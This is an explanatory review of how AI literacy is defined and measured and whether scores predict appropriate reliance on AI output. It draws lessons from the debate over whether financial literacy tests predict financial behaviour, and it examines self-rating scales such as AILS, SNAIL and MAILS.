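# Measuring AI literacy and whether it predicts appropriate reliance on AI

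## What AI literacy means and why people want to measure it

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a non-specialist needs to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence systems. Researchers have written definitions, questionnaires and tests for it, and governments have put it into school frameworks and law. Much of this work is based on the expectation that people who score well will use AI more safely. In particular, they are expected to accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

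A made-up but ordinary example shows why we need to check whether AI literacy predicts appropriate reliance. An office worker attends a training session on AI and can explain afterwards that chatbots make things up because language models produce text that is plausible given their training, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. That same afternoon, she asks a chatbot how many households in her district lack broadband. It gives a figure and cites a council report that doesn't exist. The figure looks about right and the report sounds like something a council would publish, so she pastes both into a funding application.

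This worker would probably rate her own AI skills highly on a questionnaire, and on a test about how chatbots work she would get the question about invented facts right. Only a record of what she did with the chatbot's answer would reveal the problem. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of existing measures, describes how a person can answer conceptual questions about language models and still accept an unsupported claim because the prose sounds convincing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing about such errors from catching one in one's own work under time pressure. These remarks describe what can happen, and data are needed to show how often it does.

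Researchers use three kinds of instrument to measure AI literacy. On a self-rating scale, people rate their own knowledge or abilities. A knowledge test has questions about AI with right and wrong answers. A behavioural measure scores what people do with AI output in a task.

### What the definitions include

Later reviews usually start from the definition in *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which describes AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. To identify these competencies, Long and Magerko read or skimmed 150 documents, including research papers, course syllabuses and opinion polls, looking for what experts think non-technical learners should know and what misconceptions those learners hold. They sorted the results under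 five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it.

The competencies on the list differ in kind. Recognising that computers often learn from data is knowledge, while imagining future applications of AI and their effects is more of a skill. Competency 5 involves both knowledge and conduct. A person should identify which problems AI handles well and which are harder for it, then use this knowledge to decide when to use AI and when to use human skills. The office worker had a fair amount of the knowledge but failed to use it in deciding. Long and Magerko wrote only that accurate knowledge of AI's abilities "can" help people decide when to trust it, and they offered their framework as the start of a conversation. They could use their method to find out what experts consider important, but not which competencies change what people do.

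The correct answers for Competency 5 also change over time. In 2020, Long and Magerko wrote that humans were still better at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge. If a test treated that claim as the correct answer today, some well-informed people would be marked wrong.

Ng and colleagues (2021) sorted the literature differently. As Peh and colleagues summarise it, their scheme has four parts: understanding what AI is, using it, judging it and making things with it, and the ethics of AI. This scheme also mixes knowledge, in the first part, with practical ability, in the next two. Ethics is hard to classify because a person can know the ethical issues, care about them, or behave well, and the three don't always go together.

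*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, the newest of the large frameworks, explicitly includes attitudes in AI literacy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission finished it in June 2026 for primary and secondary schools. Its abstract describes AI literacy as a set of knowledge, skills and attitudes, and the attitudes include being curious, reflective and responsible. One competence, that learners should "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected", is very close to appropriate reliance. At the basic level of this competence, learners understand why they should verify AI output and recognise how they could. At the intermediate level they verify it, for example by checking a chatbot's restaurant tips for their home town against other sources. At the advanced level they justify a decision to accept, revise or reject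 it.

So a pupil could reach the basic level without ever having caught an error. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), which presents the finished framework, adds that deciding not to use AI at all can be responsible and informed conduct. A teacher can work with a definition this broad, but anyone turning it into a single score must decide how much weight to give a correct answer, a good attitude and a sensible action. Two tests that weight these differently can measure different things under the same name.

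### Who wants scores, and for what

Frameworks describe what people should be able to do but, as Peh and colleagues point out, don't by themselves measure whether people can do it. The largest attempt to measure AI literacy will come from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. The 2029 round will include a new domain, Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy, and will span more than 90 countries and economies, according to ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run it. In the first draft of the domain's framework, *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework*, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) justify the test on the practical grounds that schools and governments are already putting effort into teaching these skills, and somebody should monitor whether the teaching works.

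According to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*, the PISA test will simulate realistic online settings, including social media and generative AI tools, rather than only asking students how skilled they feel. In the draft's example task, a student gets instructions through a chat window, examines a news page and runs searches in a simulated browser. This is closer to measuring behaviour than a multiple-choice question is, but unlike the office worker, students in a test know that someone is assessing their judgement.

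European law gives another reason to measure AI literacy, though a weaker one than it did at the start of 2026. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required both "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", the organisations that use them, to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened that duty. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

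Article 4 now requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of staff and others who use AI on their behalf, but states that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. Recital 8 of the amending regulation explains the change by citing the burden on smaller companies and the poor fit of one strict rule for very different organisations. It assumes that literacy equips people to make informed decisions about AI, and does not discuss whether literate staff use AI more safely.

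The duty has therefore survived, but it sets no level that a test could certify. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells organisations in *AI literacy* that they need no standard training or certificate. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results, and recommends keeping good records. An attendance list would help show that an employer took measures, but not that anyone now handles AI output better. The European technology policy think tank interface writes in a brief on workplace AI literacy that no published evidence shows any public or private programme doing what Article 4 requires. It calls for a way to measure what workers know, matched to their roles.

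Employers also have a motive apart from the law. Peh and colleagues, who have a stake in the matter because they are developing a work-sample test, argue that employers want to know how well a particular person works with AI and whether they can trust the result. A school system tracking its teaching, a company documenting its training and a manager choosing between applicants might all use the same score to support different conclusions.

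### How to judge a score

A few ideas from the theory of measurement recur in every dispute about such scores.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 (one score falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). Its square, *r*², is the explained variance, the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of .5 therefore explains a quarter of the variance. The table uses three correlations that Verí reports from studies of German-speaking adults. Its last column converts each correlation into the probability that a person in the top half on one measure is also in the top half on the other, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves.

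| Pair of scores | *r* | *r*² | Chance of top half on both, given top half on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | .58 | 34% | 70% |
| A self-rating scale and an older knowledge test | .21 | 4% | 57% |
| A self-rating scale and a newer knowledge test | .04 | 0.2% | 51% |

If there were no relationship, the chance would be 50%, so guessing who knows more about AI from the self-ratings in the last row is about as accurate as flipping a coin.

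Reliability is the consistency of a score across items, occasions or markers. If a quiz ranks a class in one order on Monday and a very different order on Thursday, with no teaching in between, it has low reliability. In classical test theory, an observed score *X* is a true score *T* plus random error *E*, and reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*. Longer tests are more reliable because random errors partly cancel out. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of .70, using equally good questions, raises its reliability to about .82.

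Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. The expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If knowledge and error-catching truly correlate at .50, but the knowledge test has a reliability of .80 and the error-catching task only .40, the expected correlation is about .28. Behavioural tasks are prone to low reliability because a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so one invented council report provides little evidence about an office worker. Peh and colleagues call this dependence the most important empirical result about performance tests.

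Validity is how far evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. A quiz on AI vocabulary may be valid for judging whether someone knows the terms, but not whether they can safely draft funding applications with a chatbot. Measurement theorists therefore attach validity to the interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test itself. Scores can mislead when a test leaves out part of what it should cover, as when a test of "evaluating AI" never shows any AI output. They can also mislead when a test measures something it shouldn't, as when long and difficult wording turns an AI test partly into a reading test.

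Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a separately measured outcome. To measure it for the vocabulary quiz, a researcher might give the quiz to a hundred clerks in January, count how many planted errors each clerk misses in AI-written drafts in March, and correlate the quiz scores with the error counts.

Incremental validity is how much a score improves prediction beyond other known predictors. If reading ability and subject knowledge together explain 20% of the differences between the clerks, and adding the AI quiz raises this to 22%, the quiz contributes two percentage points, even if its correlation alone was high. Jin and colleagues (2025), whose study Verí describes, used this kind of design with 83 people. They predicted task performance from a knowledge test and a self-rating together, controlling for baseline performance and skill at reading visualisations. The self-rating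 made no statistically significant contribution.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from a high AI literacy score to safer use needs four premises:

1. The score reflects real knowledge or skill.
2. That knowledge or skill helps people tell right AI output from wrong.
3. People act on the difference.
4. Acting on it makes their use of AI safer.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane, whose work Peh and colleagues summarise, treats validation as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, from the score to performance on similar tasks, from there to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision. Each inference rests on assumptions that need their own evidence, and good evidence for one inference doesn't support the others.

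An AI literacy score from a self-rating scale may reflect a person's confidence rather than their knowledge. On an unsupervised online test, the score may reflect a chatbot's knowledge if the person pasted the questions into one.

The most contestable step is from knowing about AI to telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue for this step in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*. They want people to have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. They argue that this is possible only if people understand at least roughly what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails, and that without this understanding people fall back on superficial cues. This is a theoretical argument for a way of teaching. It is plausible as far as it goes, since someone who knows that chatbots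 are unreliable on exact citations has a reason to check those first.

But much of what people learn about AI is more general than that. "Chatbots sometimes invent facts" applies equally to every sentence a chatbot produces. Knowing it can make a reader warier of all of them without helping to pick out the false one, so the reader rejects more good answers along with the bad. Familiarity with what the council publishes, or a two-minute search, would have exposed the council report, and neither requires knowing anything about language models.

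People may also notice a doubtful claim and use it anyway, for example because a deadline is close, checking would take half an hour, and nobody has ever complained. In such cases, they have the knowledge and judgement they need but don't act on them.

People who are better at using AI may also use it more, so they may be no safer overall even if they have good habits with each answer. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong. A cautious beginner asks 20 questions a week, gets two wrong answers and catches one. A skilled user asks 100, gets ten wrong answers and catches eight. The skilled user catches 80% of the errors, compared with the beginner's 50%, but still misses twice as many. Whether that counts as less safe depends on how much harm the errors do and how much good the extra 80 answers did.

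The argument can fail without any single premise being false, because several modest weaknesses add up. If each of the four steps corresponds to a correlation of .5, which psychologists would consider strong, and nothing else connects the score to safe use, the correlation between the score and safe use is .5⁴, or about .06. The score would then explain about 0.4% of the differences in how safely people use AI.

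A score could also predict safer use even if AI literacy doesn't cause it. Well-educated people may do better on AI tests and also catch more errors because they know more about the subjects they ask about. An employer choosing between applicants could still use the score, since it only needs a prediction. A school, or a company training its staff under Article 4, needs its lessons to make people's use of AI safer, and those lessons might raise every score without reducing the number of invented facts that people accept.

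## What the dispute over financial literacy scores shows about validity

Economists and consumer researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether people who score well on financial literacy tests manage their money better, and whether teaching that raises the scores changes what people do. The tests look a lot like tests of AI literacy. Most are short and ask for facts, and policymakers have taken low scores as a reason to pay for teaching.

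### Three questions about money

Until the mid-2000s, hardly any researchers had tested the public's financial knowledge directly. *Financial literacy in the DNB Household Survey*, a review of Dutch survey data, reports that researchers often used years of education or financial behaviour as a stand-in for literacy. If financial behaviour is the measure of literacy, researchers can't test whether literacy predicts that behaviour.

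The economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell wrote a small set of questions for the 2004 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. Three of them became the standard test. More than 20 national surveys have included them, according to Bucher-Koenen, Alessie and colleagues (2025), in *Fearless Woman*, who used this Dutch version:

1. **Interest.** You put €100 in a savings account at 2% a year. After five years, do you have more than €102, exactly €102 or less than €102? (More.)
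2. **Inflation.** Your account pays 1% a year and inflation is 2%. After a year, does the money in it buy more than today, the same or less? (Less.)
3. **Diversification.** True or false: a single company's stock is usually safer than a stock mutual fund, which spreads money over many companies. (False.)

Respondents can also say that they don't know, or refuse to answer.

Scores on questions like these correlate with many financial behaviours. *Financial Literacy and Stock Market Participation* (van Rooij, Lusardi and Alessie, 2007; the working paper for an article published in 2011) cites American studies in which people with low scores were less likely to plan for retirement and had less wealth. It also cites work in which people who couldn't work out an interest rate from a series of payments borrowed more, and people with low financial literacy were more likely to have high-interest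 mortgages.

Van Rooij and colleagues asked 1,508 Dutch households 16 questions, five on basic ideas and eleven more advanced ones on stocks, bonds and funds. Of the people who scored in the lowest quarter on the advanced questions, 8% owned stocks or mutual funds, compared with 24% of the whole sample. Some of that gap reflects money and schooling. But after allowing for age, education, income, wealth and several other factors, the study still found that a person one standard deviation higher on the advanced score was about 8 percentage points more likely to own stocks, compared with about 9 points for someone with a university degree.

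They also checked whether the score predicted having a savings account, and it didn't. This supports their reading of the score. Opening a savings account requires little understanding, so a test of financial sophistication shouldn't predict who has one, whereas a test that mostly measured general prudence might.

### A weak link, and a weaker one for teaching

The main challenge came from Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2013). Their meta-analysis, *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors*, published in *Management Science* in 2014, statistically pooled the results of 201 studies from 168 papers. They suspected that earlier reviewers had reached opposite conclusions because those reviewers had mixed two kinds of evidence. In 111 of the studies, researchers tested people's knowledge and compared the scores with behaviour. In the other 90, researchers looked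 at what happened after people received some financial education.

The difference was large. Test scores had an average correlation of .134 with behaviour, which is 1.8% of the variance. Education had an average correlation of .032, or 0.1%. Both figures also shrank as the research designs got better:

| Type of study | Studies | Average *r* | *r*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, ordinary regression | 87 | .153 | 2.3% |
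| Test scores, with an instrumental variable | 24 | .070 | 0.5% |
| Education, without random assignment | 75 | .034 | 0.1% |
| Education, randomised trials | 15 | .009 | 0.01% |

An instrumental variable affects knowledge and can affect behaviour only through it. Having had economics lessons at school may be one. Researchers use such variables to separate the effect of knowledge on behaviour from the effects of other things knowledgeable people have in common.

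Even the highest correlation in the table, .153, is modest. It means that a person in the top half on the test has about a 55% chance of being in the top half on behaviour. The 95% confidence interval for the randomised trials ran from −.004 to .022, so those trials gave no clear evidence that education had any effect.

The trials can't show that financial knowledge doesn't matter, because the courses taught so little. In the twelve papers that measured knowledge as well as behaviour, the education explained only 0.44% of the variance in knowledge, which is a correlation of about .066. Fernandes and colleagues compare this with 2.25% of variance explained for science and mathematics teaching. Even if the whole correlation of .134 between knowledge and behaviour were causal, a course that raised knowledge by this little would have a correlation with behaviour of only .066 × .134, or about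 .009. The randomised trials found the same figure, though the match is partly luck because the twelve papers and the fifteen trials aren't the same set.

The effects of teaching also faded as people forgot what they had learned. Across the studies that reported the length and timing of the teaching, one hour immediately before a decision had about the same estimated effect as twelve hours given ten months earlier. After about a year and a half, even 24 hours of teaching had no statistically detectable effect. Fernandes and colleagues therefore recommend "just-in-time" education, such as explaining mortgages to people who are about to choose one.

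They also suspected that people who know about finance might differ from others in ways that earlier researchers hadn't measured, and that those differences might cause the behaviour. To check, they surveyed 543 American adults and then a nationally representative sample of 506. They asked about five behaviours, including whether people had an emergency fund and whether they had ever tried to work out how much they needed for retirement. They gave everyone a 13-question knowledge test and measured four traits: numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities), the habit of planning one's spending, confidence in finding financial information, and willingness to take investment risks.

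With only demographic controls, such as age and income, the knowledge score predicted all five behaviours in both surveys. Once the four traits were added, it was a statistically significant predictor of one behaviour in the first survey and two in the second. The change was most striking for emergency funds in the second survey, where each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% higher odds of having a fund before the traits were added and about 1% afterwards.

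That case is also the most extreme of the ten, and counting how many results stay significant exaggerates the change. In the first survey, the coefficient for the emergency fund fell only from .070 to .059, but the estimate became less precise, so it was no longer significant. The coefficient for savings and investment behaviour in the same survey rose. Across all ten comparisons, the typical fall was about 30%. The traits therefore accounted for part of the link between knowledge and behaviour, but in most cases a fair amount of it remained.

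All of these behaviours were also self-reported. Someone who likes to appear organised may claim both to plan their spending and to have an emergency fund, and this alone would make planning look like a strong predictor.

### How a third variable can produce a correlation

A confounder is a third variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. Suppose that financial knowledge and good financial behaviour correlate at .20, and that numeracy correlates at .50 with knowledge and .40 with behaviour. The partial correlation estimates how closely knowledge and behaviour go together among people who are equally numerate. With *K* for knowledge, *B* for behaviour and *N* for numeracy, the formula is:

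*r*(*KB* given *N*) = (*r*(*KB*) − *r*(*KN*) × *r*(*BN*)) / √[(1 − *r*(*KN*)²) × (1 − *r*(*BN*)²)]

The partial correlation is zero because its numerator is .20 − (.50 × .40) = 0 and its denominator is √(.75 × .84), or about .79.

If numeracy were the only connection between knowledge and behaviour, their correlation would be .50 × .40 = .20, which is the whole correlation here. A bank that already knew how numerate its customers were could not predict their behaviour any better by adding their knowledge scores, so the knowledge test has no incremental validity over a numeracy test.

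The zero doesn't show what causes what. Studying finance might make people more numerate, and being numerate might then help them manage money better. Finance lessons would then work, yet the three correlations could be exactly the same. Controlling for numeracy would hide the lessons' benefit, because they would help by improving numeracy.

A partial correlation can also mislead in the other direction when researchers measure the confounder badly. If the numeracy test had a reliability of .64, its correlations with knowledge and behaviour would shrink to .40 and .32, and the partial correlation would be about .08 instead of zero. A researcher could then report that knowledge predicts behaviour "after controlling for numeracy" when the remaining correlation is entirely due to the part of numeracy the test missed.

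In the second survey by Fernandes and colleagues, numeracy alone explains little of the link between financial knowledge and having an emergency fund. Knowledge and numeracy correlated at .63, which is higher than in the example. Having an emergency fund correlated at .33 with knowledge and .21 with numeracy. Controlling for numeracy lowers the correlation between knowledge and having a fund only from .33 to about .26. The link came close to zero only after controlling for all four traits as well as demographics.

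The dispute about those traits, like the one about numeracy, is hard to resolve because a survey that measures everything at once can't show what causes what. Fernandes and colleagues accept that their data fit several explanations. Planning might cause good behaviour, with knowledge correlated but having no effect of its own. Or knowledge might lead people to plan, and planning might lead them to save, as Lusardi and Mitchell have argued.

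### Why a later meta-analysis found more

Randomised trials can give better evidence, and by 2022 there were many more of them. Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022), in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, pooled 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants. They found that education improved both knowledge and behaviour on average, by amounts they call economically meaningful. *The Meta-Analysis of Financial Education Programs*, a summary from the financial literacy research centre GFLEC, states that "Financial education works" and describes the effects as three to five times greater than earlier estimates.

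Lusardi co-wrote both the standard questions and this meta-analysis. That is a reason to look carefully at its numbers but not to dismiss them, because random assignment leaves less room for judgement than a survey does.

Much of the disagreement probably arose because the later meta-analysis had more evidence. Fernandes and colleagues had 15 randomised trials with about 23,000 participants. Kaiser and colleagues had five times as many trials and about seven times as many people. Kaiser and colleagues also left out non-randomised studies, but this can't explain their more favourable result, because in the earlier meta-analysis those studies had shown larger effects than the trials.

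The average effect also depends on how researchers weight the trials. Fernandes and colleagues gave more weight to more precise studies, so the largest studies dominated the average. They also noticed that small studies tended to report larger effects, so a method that gives small trials more weight will produce a higher average. Whether small trials should get more weight depends on why they report larger effects. Their teachers may have had more time for each student, or journals may have been more likely to publish small trials when the results were positive. Kaiser and colleagues report that their findings hold after they correct for publication bias.

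The two groups also describe their results on different scales, which makes them sound further apart than they are. When half the participants receive a course, a correlation of .009 means the taught and untaught groups differ by about .018 standard deviations. An effect five times as large is .09 standard deviations. If 50 in every 100 untaught people save regularly, an effect of that size means that between 53 and 54 in every 100 taught people do. A government might be pleased with three or four extra savers per hundred from a cheap course. But the same effect explains only 0.2% of the variance in saving, so "it works" and "it explains almost nothing" can both be accurate.

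The trials show that courses changed behaviour on average, but they don't show that test scores are a valid way to judge individuals. The courses may have worked by teaching facts, by getting people to set a savings goal, or by reminding them that they had meant to open an account. To find out whether the score identifies who will manage money well, researchers have to compare scores with behaviour, and then they need to know what the score measures.

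### What goes into a score besides knowledge

Financial literacy scores partly reflect luck with how the questions are worded. Van Rooij and colleagues gave opposite forms of the same question to two randomly chosen groups, which should have had about the same knowledge. One group judged the false statement that a company's stock is usually safer than a stock mutual fund, and 63.4% answered correctly. The other group judged the true statement that a stock mutual fund is usually safer than a company's stock, and only 32.3% answered correctly.

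Van Rooij and colleagues mention that students tend to answer "false" when they aren't sure, which may explain this. We can use that tendency to estimate roughly how many people knew the answer. In the second group, 38.1% wrongly answered "false". If the same share of the first group would have said "false" without knowing, only 63.4 − 38.1, or about 25%, knew the answer. The same calculation from the "true" answers gives about 20%. So perhaps at most a quarter of respondents understood the question, although nearly two-thirds of the first group answered it correctly.

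This is almost word for word the diversification question in the standard three, which uses the version where "false" is correct. The problem doesn't affect every question. When van Rooij and colleagues reversed a simpler question about whether stocks or bonds are riskier, the share of correct answers barely changed.

Financial literacy scores partly reflect confidence because researchers usually count "don't know" as a wrong answer. A person who is 70% sure and picks an answer will tend to outscore someone equally sure who chooses "don't know". To test how much this matters, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues gave the three questions twice to the same 1,532 Dutch adults in 2012. The first survey, in May, included a "do not know" option. The second, about six weeks later, removed that option and asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after each question.

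Removing the option raised the share of men who got all three questions right from 58% to 75%, and the share of women from 29% to 60%. The gap fell by about half. People who had seen the questions in May did no better in the second round than people who hadn't, so practice doesn't explain the rise.

Some of those extra correct answers were guesses, so Bucher-Koenen and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate the probability that each person knows each answer. The model uses both sets of responses, the confidence ratings and the person's background. They attribute about 70% of the gender gap to knowledge and 30% to confidence.

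The evidence that people know more than they admit is stronger for some questions than others. On the interest question, about 70% of those who had said "do not know" in May chose the right answer when they had to choose, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, but this group had only 79 people. On the diversification question, around 70% of the 638 people in the same position also chose correctly. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing between true and false. But if unsure people lean towards "false" as strongly as the reversed-wording experiment suggests, guessing would produce about 76% correct answers. Many of the people who said they didn't know the answer to the diversification question may therefore not have known it.

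Both knowledge and confidence were linked to owning stocks. A conventional score mixes the two, so some of its power to predict investment may come from the confidence of people who don't like to answer "don't know". Bucher-Koenen and colleagues suggest that researchers who have only the standard data include the number of "don't know" answers as a separate predictor.

Asking people to rate their own knowledge is a less direct and worse way to measure it than testing them. Before their test, van Rooij and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of economics from 1 to 7. They describe the relationship between these ratings and the test scores as very strong. It is clear enough for groups, but the ratings are less reliable for individuals. Among people who rated themselves 6, nearly a third scored in the bottom half on the advanced questions.

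The surveys by Fernandes and colleagues included a confidence scale with items such as "I know the right questions to ask when making financial investment decisions". Scores on this scale correlated with tested financial knowledge at .31, .23 and .27 in three samples, so the two shared between 5% and 10% of their variance. These correlations are similar to the .21 between an AI self-rating scale and an older AI knowledge test.

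Yet confidence sometimes predicted behaviour better than knowledge did. In the first of the two behaviour surveys, having an emergency fund correlated at .39 with confidence and .21 with tested knowledge. A self-rating scale could therefore have some predictive validity without measuring knowledge well. It might reflect a willingness to act, or a tendency to give flattering answers, which would also affect how people report their behaviour. Distinguishing between these explanations would require bank records instead of self-reports.

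### Learning by handling money

People also learn about finance from owning investments. An employee whose company enrols her in a pension fund starts getting statements about stocks and bonds, and a few years later she can answer questions about them. Her score is high because she invests (reverse causation), but a researcher who surveys people once will see only that investors score well.

Van Rooij and colleagues found that advanced financial knowledge was higher among the middle-aged than among the young, and noted that people may learn as they get older and take part in financial markets. To get around this problem, they used earlier training in economics as an instrumental variable. Buying stocks at 45 can't have caused someone to study economics at 17. If people with that training are more likely to own stocks, and the training matters only because of the knowledge it gave them, then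 the knowledge must affect stock ownership.

That second "if" is hard to defend. A teenager who chooses economics may already be more interested in money than her classmates, and that interest could lead her to buy stocks regardless of what she learned in class.

Researchers also disagree about what such studies found. Lusardi and Mitchell have pointed to studies in which the instrumental-variable estimates were larger than the ordinary regression estimates, which would mean that ordinary regression understates the effect of knowledge. Fernandes and colleagues reply that the instrumental-variable estimates were smaller on average across all the studies they collected.

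The Dutch study shows how both can be right. Van Rooij and colleagues excluded respondents over 70 and estimated by ordinary regression that a one-standard-deviation rise in advanced knowledge increased stock ownership by 8.2 percentage points. With the instrumental variable, the estimate doubled to 16.7 points. However, Fernandes and colleagues list the published version of this study with a correlation of .18 for ordinary regression and .06 for the instrumental variable, which looks like a steep fall.

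The likely explanation is that the two estimates differ in precision. Fernandes and colleagues often had to calculate correlations from test statistics, and a common test statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error. The standard error was 1.3 points for the ordinary estimate, which gives a ratio of about 6.3, and 7.1 points for the instrumental-variable estimate, which gives about 2.4. With a little over 1,000 respondents, these ratios convert to correlations of about .19 and .07, close to the figures in the meta-analysis. The second correlation is smaller because the estimate is much less certain, even though the estimated effect is larger. Some of the fall from .153 to .070 among studies of test scores may have the same cause, so the fall is weaker evidence of inflated correlations than it first appears.

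An estimate of 16.7 points with a standard error of 7.1 is also weak evidence, because the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points to 31.

### Questions for an AI literacy score

Researchers on financial literacy found most of these problems only after the tests were in wide use. Anyone who wants to use an AI literacy score to predict safer use of AI can ask about them in advance:

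- Do people still get a question right when its wording is reversed, and how does the scoring treat "don't know"?
- Does the score predict anything once other traits, such as numeracy and general education, are in the model?
- Did researchers observe the behaviour, or did they ask people about it?
- Did the knowledge come before the behaviour? Frequent users of chatbots may know more about them because they use them.
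- When teaching raises the score, does behaviour change too, and is the change still there a year later?

AI researchers can more easily tell whether people made the right decision than financial literacy researchers can. Whether someone should own stocks depends on their debts, their age and how soon they will need the money, and Fernandes and colleagues suggest that financial education may suffer because the right advice is so often "it depends". A researcher who gives people an AI answer with a planted error knows that they should reject it and can see within minutes whether they do, while the results of a financial decision may not be clear until retirement.

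But AI systems change far more quickly than the subject matter of the standard financial questions. €100 at 2% interest always grows to more than €102 after five years, so an answer that was correct in 2004 is still correct. Correct answers about what AI does badly go out of date, as Long and Magerko's 2020 claim about creativity shows. A person who learned such an answer a few years ago may keep rejecting good AI output long after the systems have improved, and she would still get full marks for that answer on an old test.

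This also limits how far AI researchers can pool their evidence. Fernandes and colleagues could combine studies published over more than 25 years because the interest question meant the same thing throughout. An AI literacy score might predict who catches the errors of one year's chatbots but not who catches the subtler errors of later ones, even if the test stays the same.

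## Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own AI literacy

Most instruments for measuring AI literacy ask people to rate themselves. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales in a search up to June 2024, and 13 of them were self-rating scales. These are quick to complete and need no marking. When AI systems improve, there is no answer key to update, but the same rating may come to mean something different. Someone who rated her ability to use AI as 8 out of 10 before ChatGPT came out, and gives the same rating today, is probably not describing the same ability.

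### What the scales contain

Three scales for the general public come up repeatedly in this research.

| Scale | Items | Range of answers | What the items cover | People in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS | 12 | 1 to 7 | Awareness, use, evaluation, ethics | 325 |
| SNAIL | 31 | 1 to 7 | Technical understanding, critical appraisal, practical application | 415 |
| MAILS | 34 | 0 to 10 | AI literacy, creating AI, self-efficacy, self-competency | 300 |

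The shortest is the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS). In *Measuring user competence in using artificial intelligence*, Wang, Rau and Yuan (2023) wrote 65 candidate items and kept 12, three for each of the scale's four parts. People say how far they agree, for example, that they can tell smart devices from ordinary ones (awareness), can use AI products skilfully in their daily work (use), can judge what an AI product can and can't do after trying it for a while (evaluation), and always follow ethical principles when using AI (ethics). The ethics item is awkward because few people will admit to breaking ethical principles.

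Matthias Laupichler and colleagues based the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) on a Delphi study, in which experts comment on a list of items over several rounds until they largely agree. Lintner points out that no one checked the items' content with the ordinary people the scale was meant for, either in this study or in the four later ones that tested the scale. Some of the items may have been too hard. For 14 of the 31 items, more than 15% of people in the original sample chose the lowest possible answer, so those items can't separate people who know a little from people who know nothing.

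The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) is the broadest of these questionnaires. Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023) had 300 German-speaking adults rate themselves on 68 items in November 2022, and kept 34 of the items. Nearly a fifth of the adults said they had never used AI. Eighteen of the 34 items make up the AI literacy score. They include being able to use AI to make everyday life easier, knowing definitions of AI, telling an AI from a real human, and weighing the consequences of AI for society. Four more are about programming and designing AI systems. The remaining twelve are about coping with AI, for example by keeping up with new applications or controlling one's frustration.

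### Why consistent answers don't show skill

Researchers usually support such scales with factor analysis and tests of internal consistency, two statistical methods that use only people's answers to the questionnaire.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between all the items. If people tend to rate themselves similarly on designing AI and programming it, but often quite differently on ethics, the first two items probably belong to one factor and the third to another. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers say in advance which items belong together and then check how well the answers fit that grouping.

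Carolus and colleagues' first model didn't fit the data well enough. They dropped weak items, moved three items about recognising AI into a separate factor, and took the items about creating AI out of the AI literacy factor. The revised model fitted well, and it later fitted a second sample of 219 English speakers. People therefore seem to think of creating AI as a different ability from using and understanding it. This helps with grouping the items, but it doesn't show whether people who say they understand AI actually do.

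Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to the items agree. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄* between them, and roughly equal spread in the answers to each, it is:

α = *k* × *r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r̄*)

The original AILS study found an alpha of .83. With 12 items, this corresponds to an average correlation between items of only about .29. A 34-item scale with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about .93, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even when the answers to its items are only loosely related.

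The formula for alpha does not take into account why the answers agree. A man who believes he is an excellent driver will say that he parks well, judges distances well and reacts quickly. A thousand drivers like him, some more confident than others, would produce a high alpha, and factor analysis might separate parking from motorway driving, even though nobody had watched any of them drive.

The consistency of AILS varies from one group to another. In *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, its four parts had alphas between .77 and .85. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024, *Meta AI literacy scale*) gave the scale to 149 English speakers, almost all in the UK, and found alphas from .35 for ethics to .80 for evaluation. They had shuffled the AILS items with items from other questionnaires, which may have made it harder for people to notice similar items and answer them alike.

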